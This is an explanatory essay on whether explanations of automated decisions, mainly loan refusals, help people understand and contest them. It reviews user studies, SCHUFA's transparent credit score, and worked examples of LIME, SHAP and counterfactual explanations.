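Cheng and colleagues recruited 202 people online to work out how an algorithm decided on applications to a master's programme, and analysed the answers of the 199 who passed an attention check. The algorithm was a linear model that used fifteen attributes, including test scores and grades, to sort applicants into four categories from strong reject to strong accept. About 70% of participants said they knew little or nothing about algorithms.

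Each participant saw one of five web pages, assigned at random. The "white-box" pages had a bar chart showing how the weighted attributes added up to the decision, while the "black-box" pages showed only an applicant's attributes and the result. Both types had an interactive version, where participants could change the attributes and watch the decision change, and a static version with a fixed set of applicants to browse. A control group saw only a list of the attributes.

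Everyone then answered twelve questions. Most people would guess that better grades help an applicant even if they had learned nothing about the algorithm, so Cheng and colleagues hid the names of some attributes and asked what effect raising each would have. They also asked which of several changes would help an applicant most, how the algorithm would classify an applicant, and which of three applicants had the best chance.

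The control group averaged 4.6 correct answers. The table shows how much the other groups differed from it, with an asterisk where the difference was statistically significant.

| Page | Correct answers out of 12 | Self-rated understanding, 7-point scale | Minutes spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| White-box, interactive | +2.87* | +0.69* | +7.07* |
| Black-box, interactive | +2.31* | +0.64* | +5.23* |
| White-box, static | +1.34* | +0.30 | +2.71 |
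| Black-box, static | +0.55 | +0.28 | +1.06 |

Cheng and colleagues write that all four pages raised quiz scores significantly, but their regression results show no significant gain for the static black-box page. Even the most successful group averaged only about 7.5 correct answers and spent seven minutes longer than the control group. A refusal letter is static, so the smaller gains in the lower half of the table are a better guide to how much a letter can improve understanding.

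Self-rated understanding was an unreliable guide to quiz scores. Participants answered about one more question correctly with the white-box pages than with the black-box pages, but didn't feel that they understood more. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the chart showed people how complex the model was, so they underestimated how well they had understood it. Participants who reported more technical literacy rated their understanding higher but did not score higher. Participants with a bachelor's degree scored about one question higher, but they gained no more from the explanations than other participants did.

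White-box explanations may not help everywhere. Schmude and colleagues report that a later study in finance used similar explanations and found the opposite effect on understanding.

Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested whether a readable model also helps people notice mistakes. In experiments with 3,800 people, published in 2021, participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a model. The model used either a few features or many, and only some participants could see how it worked. Those who saw a clear model with few features were better at predicting its output. But people who saw the inner workings were worse at detecting and correcting the model's large mistakes, apparently because the extra information distracted them. These participants were in the position of an operator, whereas a loan applicant has more reason to look for a mistake and often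 knows facts about herself that the lender doesn't. Still, the result is a reason not to rely on prediction quizzes alone, because the explanation that did best on prediction did worse on error detection.

### When people can predict a complex algorithm

A model's complexity does not by itself determine how easily people can predict its behavior. In *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*, Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026) propose that people can predict an algorithm if and only if it meets three conditions. It must be available, meaning that the concept behind it comes readily to mind. It must be compact, meaning that people can think of it as one concept rather than several unrelated ones. And it must be aligned, which here means only that people and the algorithm apply the concept in the same way.

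The researchers tested this with 1,250 people in the United States and 25 algorithms for ranking political posts on social media. Each participant saw a feed ranked by one algorithm, without a description of the algorithm, then practised predicting which of two new posts it would rank higher. Participants received feedback during practice, then took a test without feedback. Guessing would give 50% correct answers.

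Participants were right 85% of the time for algorithms that met all three conditions and 54% of the time for the rest. Accuracy was at least 79.6% for each of the five qualifying algorithms and at most 61.6% for each of the other twenty. One of the qualifying algorithms used a large language model to rate how well each post was written. But hardly anyone could predict an algorithm that simply counted first-person pronouns, because few people thought of pronouns as a reason to rank a post.

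Part of this result follows from the design. Popowski and colleagues made some algorithms fail the alignment condition by adding random noise, which nobody can predict. They also decided themselves which algorithms met which conditions. But the pronoun example doesn't depend on noise, and it shows that people can fail to work out even a short rule on their own.

A refused applicant sees one decision and gets no practice rounds, so she has less chance of finding the rule than these participants had. However, the lender can tell her the rule. Popowski and colleagues note that listing a model's important features can make them more available by drawing attention to them. For example, an applicant is unlikely to think of her car's age as a factor, but the lender can tell her in a notice that it is scored. Naming the features doesn't make the model compact, though. If the notice listed forty unrelated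 factors, she couldn't combine them even if she understood every one.

The experiment also showed a weakness in using prediction to test understanding. About 8% of all participants predicted at least 80% of the rankings correctly while having little or no idea of the real rule. This is possible because features tend to go together. Posts with many likes also have many shares and replies, so someone who thinks the algorithm counts replies will usually predict correctly. In lending, people who have been in a job for a long time are often older. An applicant who believes that the lender rewards age might predict most of its decisions, but she would plan badly and might file an unsuccessful age discrimination complaint. To catch such errors, a test needs cases where features that usually go together don't, such as a young applicant who has been in one job for a long time.

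### Reading too much into an explanation

People can also understand every statement in an explanation and then draw conclusions it doesn't support. Xuan and colleagues tested for this by showing 200 people online four types of truthful explanation of simple models: a display of the model's structure, a picture of its decision boundary, a counterfactual explanation, and a list of how important each feature was. For each explanation, participants judged one statement about information it contained and one about information it did not specify, and reported how confident they were.

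Participants found it harder to recognise what an explanation left out than what it contained. The feature list and the picture of the decision boundary were the easiest to understand but the most misleading. Participants understood the counterfactual explanation and the model structure less well but drew fewer unsupported conclusions from them. Those who misread an explanation's limits were more confident than those who recognised them, so asking people how sure they are would not identify the ones who need help.

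Xuan and colleagues give the example of a counterfactual explanation, which lists changes that would alter the outcome. A reader may assume the listed features are the most important ones, although the explanation contains no information about importance. The invented lender's short notice could cause a similar mistake. It mentions only the 40 points deducted for the missed payment, so the applicant might conclude that the lender refuses anyone with a missed payment. But she would qualify with the same record and income if she had been in her job for six years, since 48 plus 60 minus 40 makes 68.

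Shortening a notice makes it easier to read, but leaves readers to infer more. Xuan and colleagues suggest stating an explanation's limits explicitly and combining it with complementary explanations. In the loan notice, it would help to add, "A missed payment does not always lead to refusal."

### Understanding alone and with others

In most of these experiments people worked alone, whereas many refused applicants would show the letter to a relative or an adviser. *Better Together?* compares the two situations. Schmude and colleagues gave 43 people with little or no knowledge of AI 36 short explanations of the AMS algorithm, the Austrian system for scoring job-seekers. The explanations were questions and answers about the system's data, technical details, use and context, and participants could choose which to read. Twelve people worked alone and 31 worked in eight focus groups, two of which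 consisted of decision subjects. They solved four tasks and then decided whether the employment service should use the system.

People working alone studied the explanations in more depth and did better on the tasks, but they missed having someone to talk to. The groups used the explanations to build a shared understanding and to find arguments for and against the system. The comparison is suggestive at most, because it covered only twelve individuals and eight groups, and the group sessions lasted longer. Earlier research on learning had often found that groups did better than individuals. According to Schmude and colleagues, groups sometimes do worse because members have to keep more in mind when following a discussion and because interruptions make them lose their train of thought.

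Whether people do better alone or in a group probably depends on the task. An applicant can check the details of her own file alone if the notice shows her where to look. Judging whether the deduction for a missed payment is reasonable requires arguments, and a group may well produce more of them. None of the groups faced a decision about one of its own members, which is when an adviser usually helps.

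### Fairness, trust and the wish to appeal

It matters whether a researcher measures understanding or trust, because the evidence suggests that an explanation can improve understanding without increasing trust. In the admissions experiment, three of the four pages improved participants' quiz scores, but none changed their trust in the algorithm. Some participants objected to a machine making the decision at all, and knowing how it worked did not change that. One wanted an interview to make their case to an admissions officer in person.

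Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues, in *‘It’s Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage’*, studied the sense of justice in 2018. They wrote imaginary cases in which a computer made an unfavourable decision, such as refusing a loan or a promotion, and explained each decision in one of four ways:

- a list of the factors that counted for and against the person;
- the changes that would have led to a different result;
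- a similar case from the past;
- statistics on how people of the same age, sex or income had fared.

Participants rated how much they agreed that they understood the process, that it used appropriate factors, that it was fair, and that the person deserved the outcome.

In an online study, 325 people saw a series of cases with one of four types of explanation throughout or with none. The type of explanation made little difference to their ratings. In a second study, 65 people compared all four types for a single applicant whom four lenders or insurers had turned down, and their ratings differed clearly. They rated decisions explained by a similar past case as less fair than those explained by changes that would have led to a different result. Most refused applicants get one letter and have nothing to compare it with, so the first study is closer to their position, though the second is closer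 to that of a person who applies to several lenders.

Interviews with 19 people showed the reasons for the ratings. Some rejected the idea of judging a person by statistics about others, and some accepted a refusal more readily when the explanation included a realistic way to do better. One participant understood each factor but not how they combined into a decision, a difference that would not be visible in a single rating of "understanding".

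Binns and colleagues found that people who felt they understood the process also tended to consider it fair (a correlation of 0.40, where 1 is perfect), but the study didn't test what participants had actually understood. They warn that a style of explanation might artificially raise people's sense of justice by exploiting cognitive biases. Participants could not appeal or ask for a human review.

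A more recent study by UCD Smurfit School and Trinity College Dublin did ask about appeals. According to the Smurfit School's press release, *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, 859 adults in the UK imagined that a court had decided against them with the help of AI. One group received an explanation of how the AI worked, another an explanation of how it had reached its recommendation, and a third no explanation. All ratings were on a seven-point scale.

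| Measure | No explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence that the process was reliable | 2.82 | 4.22 |
| Emotional confidence in the process | 2.72 | 3.60 |
| Intention to appeal | 5.26 | 4.46 (how the AI worked); 4.33 (how it reached its recommendation) |

The explanations made people more willing to accept a decision that went against them, although the average intention to appeal remained above the scale's midpoint. The researchers attribute the explanations' effect on trust to a stronger sense that the procedure was fair. Feeling respected was the most important part of that sense and accounted for 61 to 72% of the relationship between explanations and trust.

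UCD Smurfit School presents the finding that explanations discourage appeals as good for the legitimacy of courts, and it may be. A person who learns that a decision was sound saves time, money and worry by not appealing. But the published figures include no test of whether people understood the explanations and no comparison between correct and mistaken decisions, so nobody can tell whether the explanations discouraged hopeless appeals or justified ones.

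The total number of appeals can fall whether or not a refusal notice helps people, so only the appeals of those with a good case show whether it has helped. Suppose a lender refuses 1,000 people, 50 of them by mistake, and half of those wrongly refused and half of the rest appeal. The lender then reviews 25 of the mistaken refusals. If a reassuring notice reduces the appeal rate to 40% for everyone, appeals fall from 500 to 400 and the lender reviews only 20 of the mistakes. If an informative notice raises the rate to 80% among those wrongly refused and lowers it to 30% among the rest, appeals fall further, to 325, but the lender reviews 40 of the mistakes.

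*Procedural Justice and Judicial AI* draws on theories of procedural justice to argue that contesting a decision has value in itself, apart from correcting errors, because it respects a litigant's dignity. On that view, a fall in appeals is a loss if people gave up because the court seemed considerate, but not if they understood their position and chose not to go on. The first possibility is a serious one because respect played a large role in the Dublin results, and a polite explanation can show respect without containing anything a person could check. Higher trust and fewer appeals should therefore not count as evidence that an explanation works.

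### Testing a refusal notice

The invented lender could test its notice before using it. Suppose it sends the short notice, with the score of 28, the threshold of 60 and the deduction for one missed payment, and adds the full point rules on a second page. It recruits people who resemble its applicants, including people without a degree, and lets them keep the notice while they answer questions like these:

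| Question | Correct answer | Ability tested |
|---|---|---|
| Another applicant earns 3,000 euros a month, has been in her job for 5 years and has one missed payment on record. Does she get the loan? | Yes, with 70 points | Predicting a new case |
| Which would give the refused applicant more points, 1,000 euros more a month or 3 more years in her job? Would either be enough? | The 3 years, with 30 points against 20; neither is enough | Saying what would change the outcome |
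| A second letter, based on the same facts, gives her score as 18. Is this correct? | No, it should be 28 | Noticing a wrong calculation |
| Her bank statement shows that she made the payment on time. What should she do, and what would her score be? | Dispute the record; 68 | Noticing a false record |
| Why does a missed payment cost 40 points? | The notice gives no reason | Recognising what is missing |

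People who think a missed payment always leads to refusal will get the first question wrong. Common sense doesn't help with the question comparing income and years in the job, so people who answer it correctly probably used the notice. A real test would need several questions for each ability, because half of those who guess on a yes-or-no question will be right.

To find out whether people recognise errors, the lender also has to include cases without errors. It could randomly give half the participants a bank statement showing that the payment listed as missed was made, and the other half a statement confirming that it was missed. If 80% of the first group and 75% of the second would dispute the refusal, participants have learned little from the notice about when to object. If the figures are 80% and 20%, the notice has helped a great deal.

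The same test could compare the full notice with a refusal without an explanation and with what Eiband and colleagues call a placebic explanation, which contains no useful information. A placebic explanation might read, "We carefully assessed all the details of your application using an advanced system." Participants would rate their trust and their sense of fairness separately from the quiz. If they trusted the placebic notice as much as the full one, the lender would know not to use trust ratings to judge comprehension.

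To see whether applicants notice errors, a lender can look back at refusals it later found, through its own checks, to be mistaken and count how many of the applicants disputed them. It can't put false entries in real files to test this.

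## Simple models and factor weights

A refusal notice can be clear, meaning easy for the applicant to understand, without being faithful to what the system computed. Suppose the invented lender writes, "We refuse everyone who has missed a payment." This is clear but false, because enough years in the same job make up for a missed payment. The lender could instead send the formula 0.02 × income + 10 × years − 40 × missed payments. This is exactly what the software computes, but many applicants couldn't use it. Paterakis and colleagues make the same distinction. They call an accurate description of a model's behaviour "complete" and an easily understood one "interpretable", and they expect an explanation to be both.

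Comprehension quizzes test only clarity. Testing faithfulness requires comparing the explanation with the model, for example by applying the explained rule to many applicants and counting how often it gives the model's result. Applicants can't do this because they don't have access to the model. An explanation can also be faithful when the data are wrong. If the applicant in the example made her payment on time, "We deducted 40 points for a missed payment" is still a faithful account of the computation.

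### Models that are readable as they stand

In her 2019 article *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin proposes that nobody should use an opaque model for high-stakes decisions, such as those made by lenders and courts, when an equally accurate readable model exists. She notes that an explanation added to an opaque model afterwards must differ from the model somewhere, because if it matched everywhere, the lender could use the explanation and discard the model. If the explanation is wrong for one loan applicant in ten, those applicants receive a false account of their refusal and have no way of knowing. An explanation can also match the model's outputs almost perfectly while relying on different features.

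Rudin argues that simple models can often match the accuracy of complex ones on data that come in tables with meaningful columns, such as credit records. Her best-known example is a short list of rules that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again from age, sex and number of earlier offences. It is about as accurate as COMPAS, a proprietary system that American courts have used for the same purpose. A readable model can still be unfair, but the unfairness is easier to find. Anyone who reads this list can see that it counts being a young man against a defendant, and can object to it.

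Opponents reply that readable models will sometimes be less accurate. Rudin's claim is only an expectation about certain kinds of data, and it is weaker for photographs or free text. If a lender decides 10,000 applications with a readable model that is one percentage point less accurate, it makes 100 more mistakes. But applicants are more likely to spot a mistake when they can follow the calculation, and a review can then correct it. Comparing accuracy alone therefore can't show whether the readable model leaves fewer people wrongly refused, because that also depends on how many of its mistakes are discovered.

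A model may also be readable to a developer but not to an applicant. State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025), in *The explanation dialogues*, note that lay users may need an explanation even of models that specialists classify as interpretable. The admissions experiment by Cheng and colleagues supports this, since even people who could see the weights of a simple linear model got many of the quiz questions wrong. A lender that chooses a readable model solves the problem of faithfulness but still has to explain the model clearly to applicants.

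### SCHUFA's points score

On 17 March 2026, SCHUFA, the German credit agency that once withheld its factors and weights as trade secrets, introduced a readable score that covers most of the country's adults. According to a client alert on Mondaq, the new score uses 12 criteria instead of about 250 inputs. heise online's *NextGen Scoring* reported on the plan beforehand, when SCHUFA was still using well over 50 different scores.

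SCHUFA describes the result as the first completely transparent credit score in the world. The scale runs from 100 to 999. Each criterion earns a certain number of points, consumers can add up the points themselves, and companies see the same total as the consumer. Six of the twelve criteria work as follows:

| Criterion | Fewest points | Most points | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment problems | 100, just after the person settles the debt; no score while it is unsettled | 264, with none on record | Mondaq |
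| Inquiries and transactions for current accounts and credit cards, past 12 months | 0, for three or more | 117, for none | SCHUFA |
| Inquiries outside banking, past 12 months | 0, for four or more | 99, for none or one | SCHUFA |
| Age of current address | 0, up to seven months | 94, from 20 years | SCHUFA |
| Age of oldest credit card | 0, under six months | 81, from 15 years | SCHUFA |
| Age of oldest bank contract | 0, under three months | 69, from 20 years | SCHUFA |

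These points are the model itself, not an approximation that could be wrong. They also let people outside SCHUFA compare the effects of different factors for the first time. Somebody who settled a debt two years ago gets 152 points for payment history, 112 fewer than a person with a clean record. Somebody who moves house after 20 years at one address loses almost as many, 94 points. SCHUFA justifies the address criterion with statistics showing that people who have lived somewhere only briefly are more likely to get into payment difficulties.

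Biallo (2026) reports SCHUFA's assurance that age, origin, gender and name are not criteria, but the alert on Mondaq lists the consumer's age as one. Even if SCHUFA is right, the table also shows that a 22-year-old can't get the highest scores, because they can't have held a credit card for 15 years or a bank contract for 20.

Independent criticism came within three months. *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), a report by vzbv, the federation of German consumer organisations, analyses complaints that advice centres received between March and May. People wrote that their rating had fallen although their finances had not changed. One man with more than 300,000 euros and no debts had a score of 695. Others objected to losing points for switching to a cheaper provider, and one asked what his flat had to do with his finances. Some who asked SCHUFA about their own score got only general information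 about the method. One man who wanted to correct the age of his address learned that he would have to pay for a certificate from the registration office.

The federation says that its cases can't show how common these problems are, and people who recalculated their score without difficulty had no reason to complain. But the complaints show which questions a list of points doesn't answer. A person whose rating dropped in March can't find the cause in the new table, because the drop came from replacing an old formula that consumers could never see. The man who asked about his flat may have understood the rule and wanted a justification for it, while the man with the wrong address date needed a correction.

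Consumers also can't tell from their score whether they will get a loan. SCHUFA says that banks use its score along with other data, and each bank sets its own threshold. SCHUFA's introduction to the new score includes no figures comparing how well the new and old scores predict payment, so the reform doesn't yet settle the dispute about accuracy.

### Fitting a simple model around one applicant

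A lender that keeps an opaque model can still attach factor weights to its decisions. A factor weight is a number for how much one input contributed to one outcome. One way to obtain such weights is LIME, which Marco Túlio Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin introduced in 2016. For a loan, it works like this:

1. The software creates many artificial applicants by altering the real applicant's data.
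2. It runs the lender's model on each of them and records the output.
3. It gives each artificial applicant an importance, which is higher the more closely they resemble the real one.
4. It fits a simple model, usually a weighted sum of a few features, to the recorded outputs.
5. The weights in this simple model become the explanation.

In symbols, LIME looks for the simple model g that makes the following quantity as small as possible:

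Σ π(z) · [f(z) − g(z)]² + Ω(g)

Here f is the lender's model, z is an artificial applicant, and π(z) is that applicant's importance. The squared bracket measures how much the two models' outputs for z differ, and the sum covers all the artificial applicants. The penalty Ω(g) grows with the complexity of g, to keep the result short enough to read.

If the invented lender applies LIME to its score and leaves the penalty aside, the simple model recovers the scoring rule exactly, at 2 points per 100 euros, 10 per year and minus 40 per missed payment. Suppose the lender instead applies LIME to the decision, using artificial applicants who earn at most 200 euros more or less than the real one, have been in their jobs for at most a year more or less, and also have one missed payment. The best of them scores 42, and the model refuses them all, so no feature seems to make any difference and all the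 weights are zero. Only a wider neighbourhood, with some applicants who have a clean record, would give the missed payment any weight. Somebody has to choose the width of the neighbourhood, and the applicant would not know about this choice.

### Dividing a score among its factors

The other widely used method, SHAP, comes from game theory. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley proposed a way of dividing a group's earnings among its members according to what each adds. SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee published in 2017, treats the features as the members and divides among them the difference between a person's score and the average score.

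To see what a feature adds, the method compares scores with and without it. But a model can't compute a score from an incomplete file, so SHAP fills the gaps with data from other people and takes the average. For a set S of features, v(S) is the average score when the features in S have the applicant's values and the rest come from other applicants. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, give the formula for the weight of feature j in a model with d features:

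φⱼ = Σ [ |S|! · (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] · [ v(S with j) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out j, and |S| is the number of features in S. The second bracket is the change in the average score when the calculation also takes the value of j from the applicant's file. The first bracket weights each change so that the result is the average change over every order in which the features could enter the calculation.

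Suppose the invented lender's average applicant earns 2,800 euros a month, has been in the job for 4 years and has 0.5 missed payments on record. The average score is then 56 + 40 − 20 = 76. With three features there are eight sets to work out:

| Taken from the applicant's own file | Average score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 76 |
| Income | 68 |
| Years in job | 56 |
| Missed payments | 56 |
| Income and years in job | 48 |
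| Income and missed payments | 48 |
| Years in job and missed payments | 36 |
| All three | 28 |

Missed payments can enter the calculation at four points. They lower the average score from 76 to 56 if they enter first, from 68 to 48 after income, from 56 to 36 after years in the job, and from 48 to 28 after both. The weight for missed payments is the average of these four changes, using shares of 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3. Every change is −20, so the weight is −20. The same procedure gives −8 for income and −20 for years in the job. The average score and the three weights add up to the applicant's score: 76 − 8 − 20 − 20 = 28.

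An applicant who reads that her job and her missed payment each lowered her score by 20 points will probably think that it doesn't matter which of them she tackles. If she stays in her job until she reaches the average of 4 years, her score will be 48 + 40 − 40 = 48, and the lender will refuse her again. If she gets the missed payment removed from her record, her score will be 48 + 20 = 68, and she will get the loan. The weights measure how far she is from the average applicant. Reaching the average on either feature would add 20 points, but the average is half a missed payment, so removing her one missed payment takes her past it to zero and adds 40.

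### Where factor weights mislead

Two methods can give different reasons for the same refusal. The LIME weights for the invented score, multiplied by the applicant's values, come to 48 for income, 20 for time in her job and −40 for the missed payment. By this measure, only the missed payment counts against her. By the Shapley values, her short time in the job counts against her as much as the missed payment does, and her income counts slightly against her. Both sets of numbers are correct, but the first compares her with somebody who has no income, no time in the job and no missed payments, and the second compares her with the average applicant. An American lender has to name its principal reasons for a refusal, and whether it includes her short time in the job could depend on the method it used.

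Opaque models make such conflicts harder to resolve, because nobody can check the weights against a known rule. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Satyapriya Krishna and colleagues found that popular explanation methods often differ on which features matter most and even on whether a feature counts for or against a person. The practitioners they asked had no principled way to decide which method to trust.

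A lender can also change the weights without changing the method, by choosing a different comparison group. Suppose it compares the applicant only with people who have recently started work. On average, they earn 2,000 euros, have been in their jobs for 1 year and have missed 0.5 payments. Their average score is 40 + 10 − 20 = 30. The applicant's weights are now +8 for income, +10 for her job and −20 for the missed payment. Two factors that counted against her now count in her favour, although neither her file nor the scoring rule has changed. A notice with Shapley values therefore means little unless it also describes the comparison group.

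The loan rule is additive, meaning that each feature contributes points regardless of the others' values. Günther and colleagues point out that Shapley values are reliable for such models, since each weight depends only on its own feature. Few machine-learning models are additive. Suppose the lender gave a bonus of 40 points to anyone who both earned at least 2,500 euros and had been in the job for at least 3 years. The applicant meets neither condition. Compared with somebody who meets both, she would get a Shapley value of −20 for each feature. But meeting only one condition would earn her none of the bonus.

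In real models, such combinations can reverse the apparent effect of a factor. Günther and colleagues trained a model to predict heart disease and examined one patient along with the 50 most similar ones. The weight for age rose with the patients' age, so a doctor would conclude that the predicted risk does too. But when the researchers changed only this patient's age in the model, the predicted risk fell. The weights of other features, such as chest pain during exercise, can also change with age, and a chart of the age weights doesn't show this. In another model, a random forest, patients of almost the same age had age weights with opposite signs. In such a case, one patient's weight is not a reliable guide to another patient's, or to the same patient's a year later.

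Several of these researchers had already shown in 2025 that factor weights are informative only if the model is simple enough. They call an explanation informative if it narrows down how the model could behave more than the prediction alone does. If the model is complex, very different decision rules can fit the same weights.

Applicants also have to trust that the lender hasn't manipulated the factor weights. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), Dylan Slack and colleagues showed how an organisation could do this. LIME and SHAP calculate weights by running the model on artificial cases, many of which don't look like real people. The organisation can train software to recognise the artificial cases and apply a harmless model to them, while using a discriminatory model on real people. A lender could therefore refuse women but produce weights for income, job and payments, with none for sex. The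 applicant could not discover this from her notice. An auditor would need access to the full system and to decisions about real people.

Simpler changes can reorder a list of reasons. Suppose the invented lender records missed card payments and missed loan payments separately, with an average of 0.25 each, and the applicant's missed payment was on a card. The two weights are −30 and +10, which still add up to −20, but missed card payments now look like a more important reason than her time in the job. Before the split, missed payments and time in the job were tied.

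### What legal experts made of the methods

State and colleagues asked whether such explanations would satisfy the GDPR. They contacted about thirty experts on law and AI, of whom nine completed a questionnaire and six gave interviews of about half an hour. The case was a bank that used a random forest to refuse loans to customers with a high predicted risk. Participants took the role of the bank's internal legal consultant and judged the explanations as ones meant for an ordinary customer.

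All participants saw a global SHAP chart, which shows how much each feature matters across all customers. They also saw two of three local methods: a SHAP chart for the individual customer; DiCE, which lists similar fictitious customers who would have got the loan; and LORE, which gives one rule that led to the refusal and another that would have led to approval.

| Method | Experts who judged it | Clear to an average customer? | Enough to contest the decision? |
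|---|---|---|---|
| Global SHAP | 9 | Generally no | No |
| Local SHAP | 8 | Divided | Evenly divided |
| DiCE | 6 | Mostly no | Yes, by a small majority |
| LORE | 4 | Evenly divided | Half no, half undecided |

With so few participants, a small majority may be a margin of one person, so little can be concluded from the differences between the local methods. The agreement about the global chart is more informative. The chart contains nothing about the individual customer, and one expert said it gave no basis for arguing that somebody was creditworthy. Another suspected the chart was misleading, because it seemed to imply that moving money from a savings account to a current account would improve the chance of a loan.

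The experts had trouble with the explanations. One described the local SHAP chart as too difficult, and an interviewee who had read some of the research was still unsure what the pictures showed. If specialists in this area of law struggle, most bank customers will too. Some experts still thought a customer could use the local chart to find out where to ask further questions, and could contest a decision without understanding the explanation. This is plausible when the file contains an error, because a customer who sees "missed payments" on a chart can check her bank statements even if she doesn't know what the length of the bar means.

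Each participant judged two refusals, one of a customer who was a high risk and one of a customer whom the model had wrongly rated as high risk. Their answers hardly differed between the two cases. They wanted to know how the model worked and why the bank considered its reasons good ones, whatever the outcome. Most also thought local SHAP and DiCE were inadequate for checking whether a decision was lawful and fair. Neither method supplies the justification that several experts wanted.

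State and colleagues recommend combining global and local explanations, adding plain-language text to the charts, avoiding mathematics and arranging the material in layers. They also suggest translations and audio versions. These proposals would mainly improve clarity. The researchers assumed that the bank's explanations were faithful to its model, so their findings don't apply to manipulation or to weights that misrepresent a complex model.

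### Explanation Cards

Günther and colleagues want whoever provides an explanation to state its limits as well. Their Explanation Cards add two things to the output of an existing method: the results of tests on how the model behaves around the case in question, and plain statements of what the reader may conclude from them. The provider, rather than the reader, would then have to work out which conclusions are safe.

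Günther and colleagues' card for factor weights is for a doctor checking a prediction of heart disease. For each feature, it has a chart of the weights of the 50 most similar patients, with a line through them that estimates the feature's effect. Two dotted lines mark the largest and smallest changes in the prediction when the software varies that feature alone. If the dotted lines are close together, the doctor can use the weights as a rough guide to what the model would predict for an older or younger patient, but she should disregard the chart if they are far apart. In the published example, the similar patients range in age from 29 to 62, so even when the dotted lines are close together, the card may describe a group that a doctor would not consider similar. Günther and colleagues acknowledge that this card is technical and wonder whether others will find a simpler one.

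The card they wrote for a loan applicant uses a counterfactual explanation. The applicant has no savings and learns that the lender would approve the loan if she saved 100 Deutschmarks. (The card comes from an old German data set.) The card then adds that:

- more than 100 marks would also be enough;
- the advice holds only as long as she doesn't open a current account;
- her housing and any other loans make no difference;
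- changes in other circumstances, such as her job or the number of people who depend on her, may lead to another refusal;
- the same advice applies to similar applicants under the age of 26.5.

Some of the information on the cards would clearly help a lay reader. Without it, she might open a current account to save money and lose the loan as a result. Xuan and colleagues found in their experiment that people had trouble recognising what an explanation left out, which is a good reason to state the limits openly. But nobody has yet tested the cards on users, and Günther and colleagues leave that to future work.

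Other parts of the card would probably puzzle her. It gives no reason why a current account should count against her. The warning about other circumstances ends in "etc.", so she doesn't know which changes are dangerous or in which direction. If she is 26 and needs a year to save the money, she can't tell whether the advice will still hold when she is 27. A more precise card would have to be longer, and she might not finish reading it.

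The example is also an easy case because the lender's model is a single decision tree, so software can determine exactly where the advice stops being valid. Rudin would propose showing the applicant the tree, or the branch that applies to her. Cards would be most useful for models that nobody can read, where the lender has to find the limits by testing many artificial cases. For those models, a card may help most by showing that an explanation is worthless. A lender has little incentive to tell its customers this, although it could use the result when choosing a model.

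For the invented loan, a card explaining the factor weights could be short: "Your time in the job and your missed payment each put you 20 points below our average applicant. With four years in the job you would have 48 points, and we would still refuse. Without the missed payment you would have 68, and we would approve." The second and third sentences give the applicant what she needs to choose between the two remedies. The weights in the first only show how she compares with other applicants.

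## Counterfactual explanations and recourse

An example of a counterfactual explanation is "Without the missed payment, we would have approved the loan." It uses no factor weights or comparison group, so it avoids the main problems of LIME and SHAP. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed giving people such explanations after automated decisions, including favourable ones. Wachter and Mittelstadt had argued that the GDPR contained no right to explanation, and they offered counterfactuals as something companies could provide anyway. They hoped these would help people understand a decision, contest it and get a better one in future.

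### Searching for the smallest change

A counterfactual explanation, as Wachter and colleagues define it, states the score and the values that produced it. It then gives different values for some of the variables and the score they would have produced if everything else had stayed the same. Ideally, the change in values is as small as possible. In their example, a lender tells a rejected applicant who earns £30,000 that he would have got the loan if he had earned £45,000.

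To find such a change, software looks for an altered file x′ that solves this problem:

min over x′, max over λ: λ · [f(x′) − y′]² + d(x, x′)

- x is the applicant's real file, here 2,400 euros a month, 2 years in the job and 1 missed payment.
- f(x′) is the model's output for the altered file.
- y′ is the output she wants, here a score of 60.
- d(x, x′) is the distance between the two files.
- λ sets how much missing the target counts compared with distance.

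The software adjusts the case while the model's weights stay fixed, which is the reverse of training. If it raises the applicant's income to 3,000 euros, her score is 40, which is 20 short of the target, so the squared difference is 400. With a small λ, this file might still have the lowest total because it is close to the real one. The software therefore increases λ step by step until the score is close enough to 60. At 4,000 euros the squared difference is zero, and only the distance from the real file remains.

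The squared bracket also penalises scores above the target, such as the 68 she would have without the missed payment, even though the lender doesn't mind if she exceeds 60. *Algorithmic Recourse* (Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera, 2020) frames the problem as finding the nearest file for which the decision is different, which suits the points rule better.

A counterfactual explanation describes how a decision depended on facts about the applicant, so a lender can give her one without disclosing the model's weights. Finding the explanation still requires running the model many times. Wachter and colleagues also used the model's gradients, which show how its output responds to small changes in each input, but other search methods only run the model on altered applications and record the results. The applicant does not need any of this information to understand the explanation. Wachter and colleagues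 tested their method on a small neural network with 941 weights, far too many to explain one by one, and obtained sentences about a single exam score.

### Many true answers

At least three single changes would have got the applicant her loan: no missed payment, an income of 4,000 euros, or six years in her job. Which is smallest depends on how the lender measures the size of a change.

A simple sum of the differences between the two files depends on the units, so Wachter and colleagues suggest first dividing each difference by the feature's median absolute deviation, a measure of how widely people vary. To calculate it, one finds the feature's median, notes how far each person is from it, and takes the median of those distances. Suppose the deviation is 500 euros for income, 3 years for time in the job and 0.5 for missed payments.

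| Change | Score | Plain distance, income in euros | Plain distance, income in tens of thousands of euros | Distance divided by median absolute deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No missed payment | 68 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Income of 4,000 euros | 60 | 1,600 | 0.16 | 3.2 |
| Six years in the job | 68 | 4 | 4 | 1.33 |

Each of the three changes is the nearest by one of these measures. Changes can also be combined. For example, five years in the job and an income of 2,500 euros would also give her 60 points, at a weighted distance of only 1.2. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) distinguishes five types of counterfactual. Some are short but may not exist for a given decision, while others always exist but can be very numerous, especially when features such as income have many possible values.

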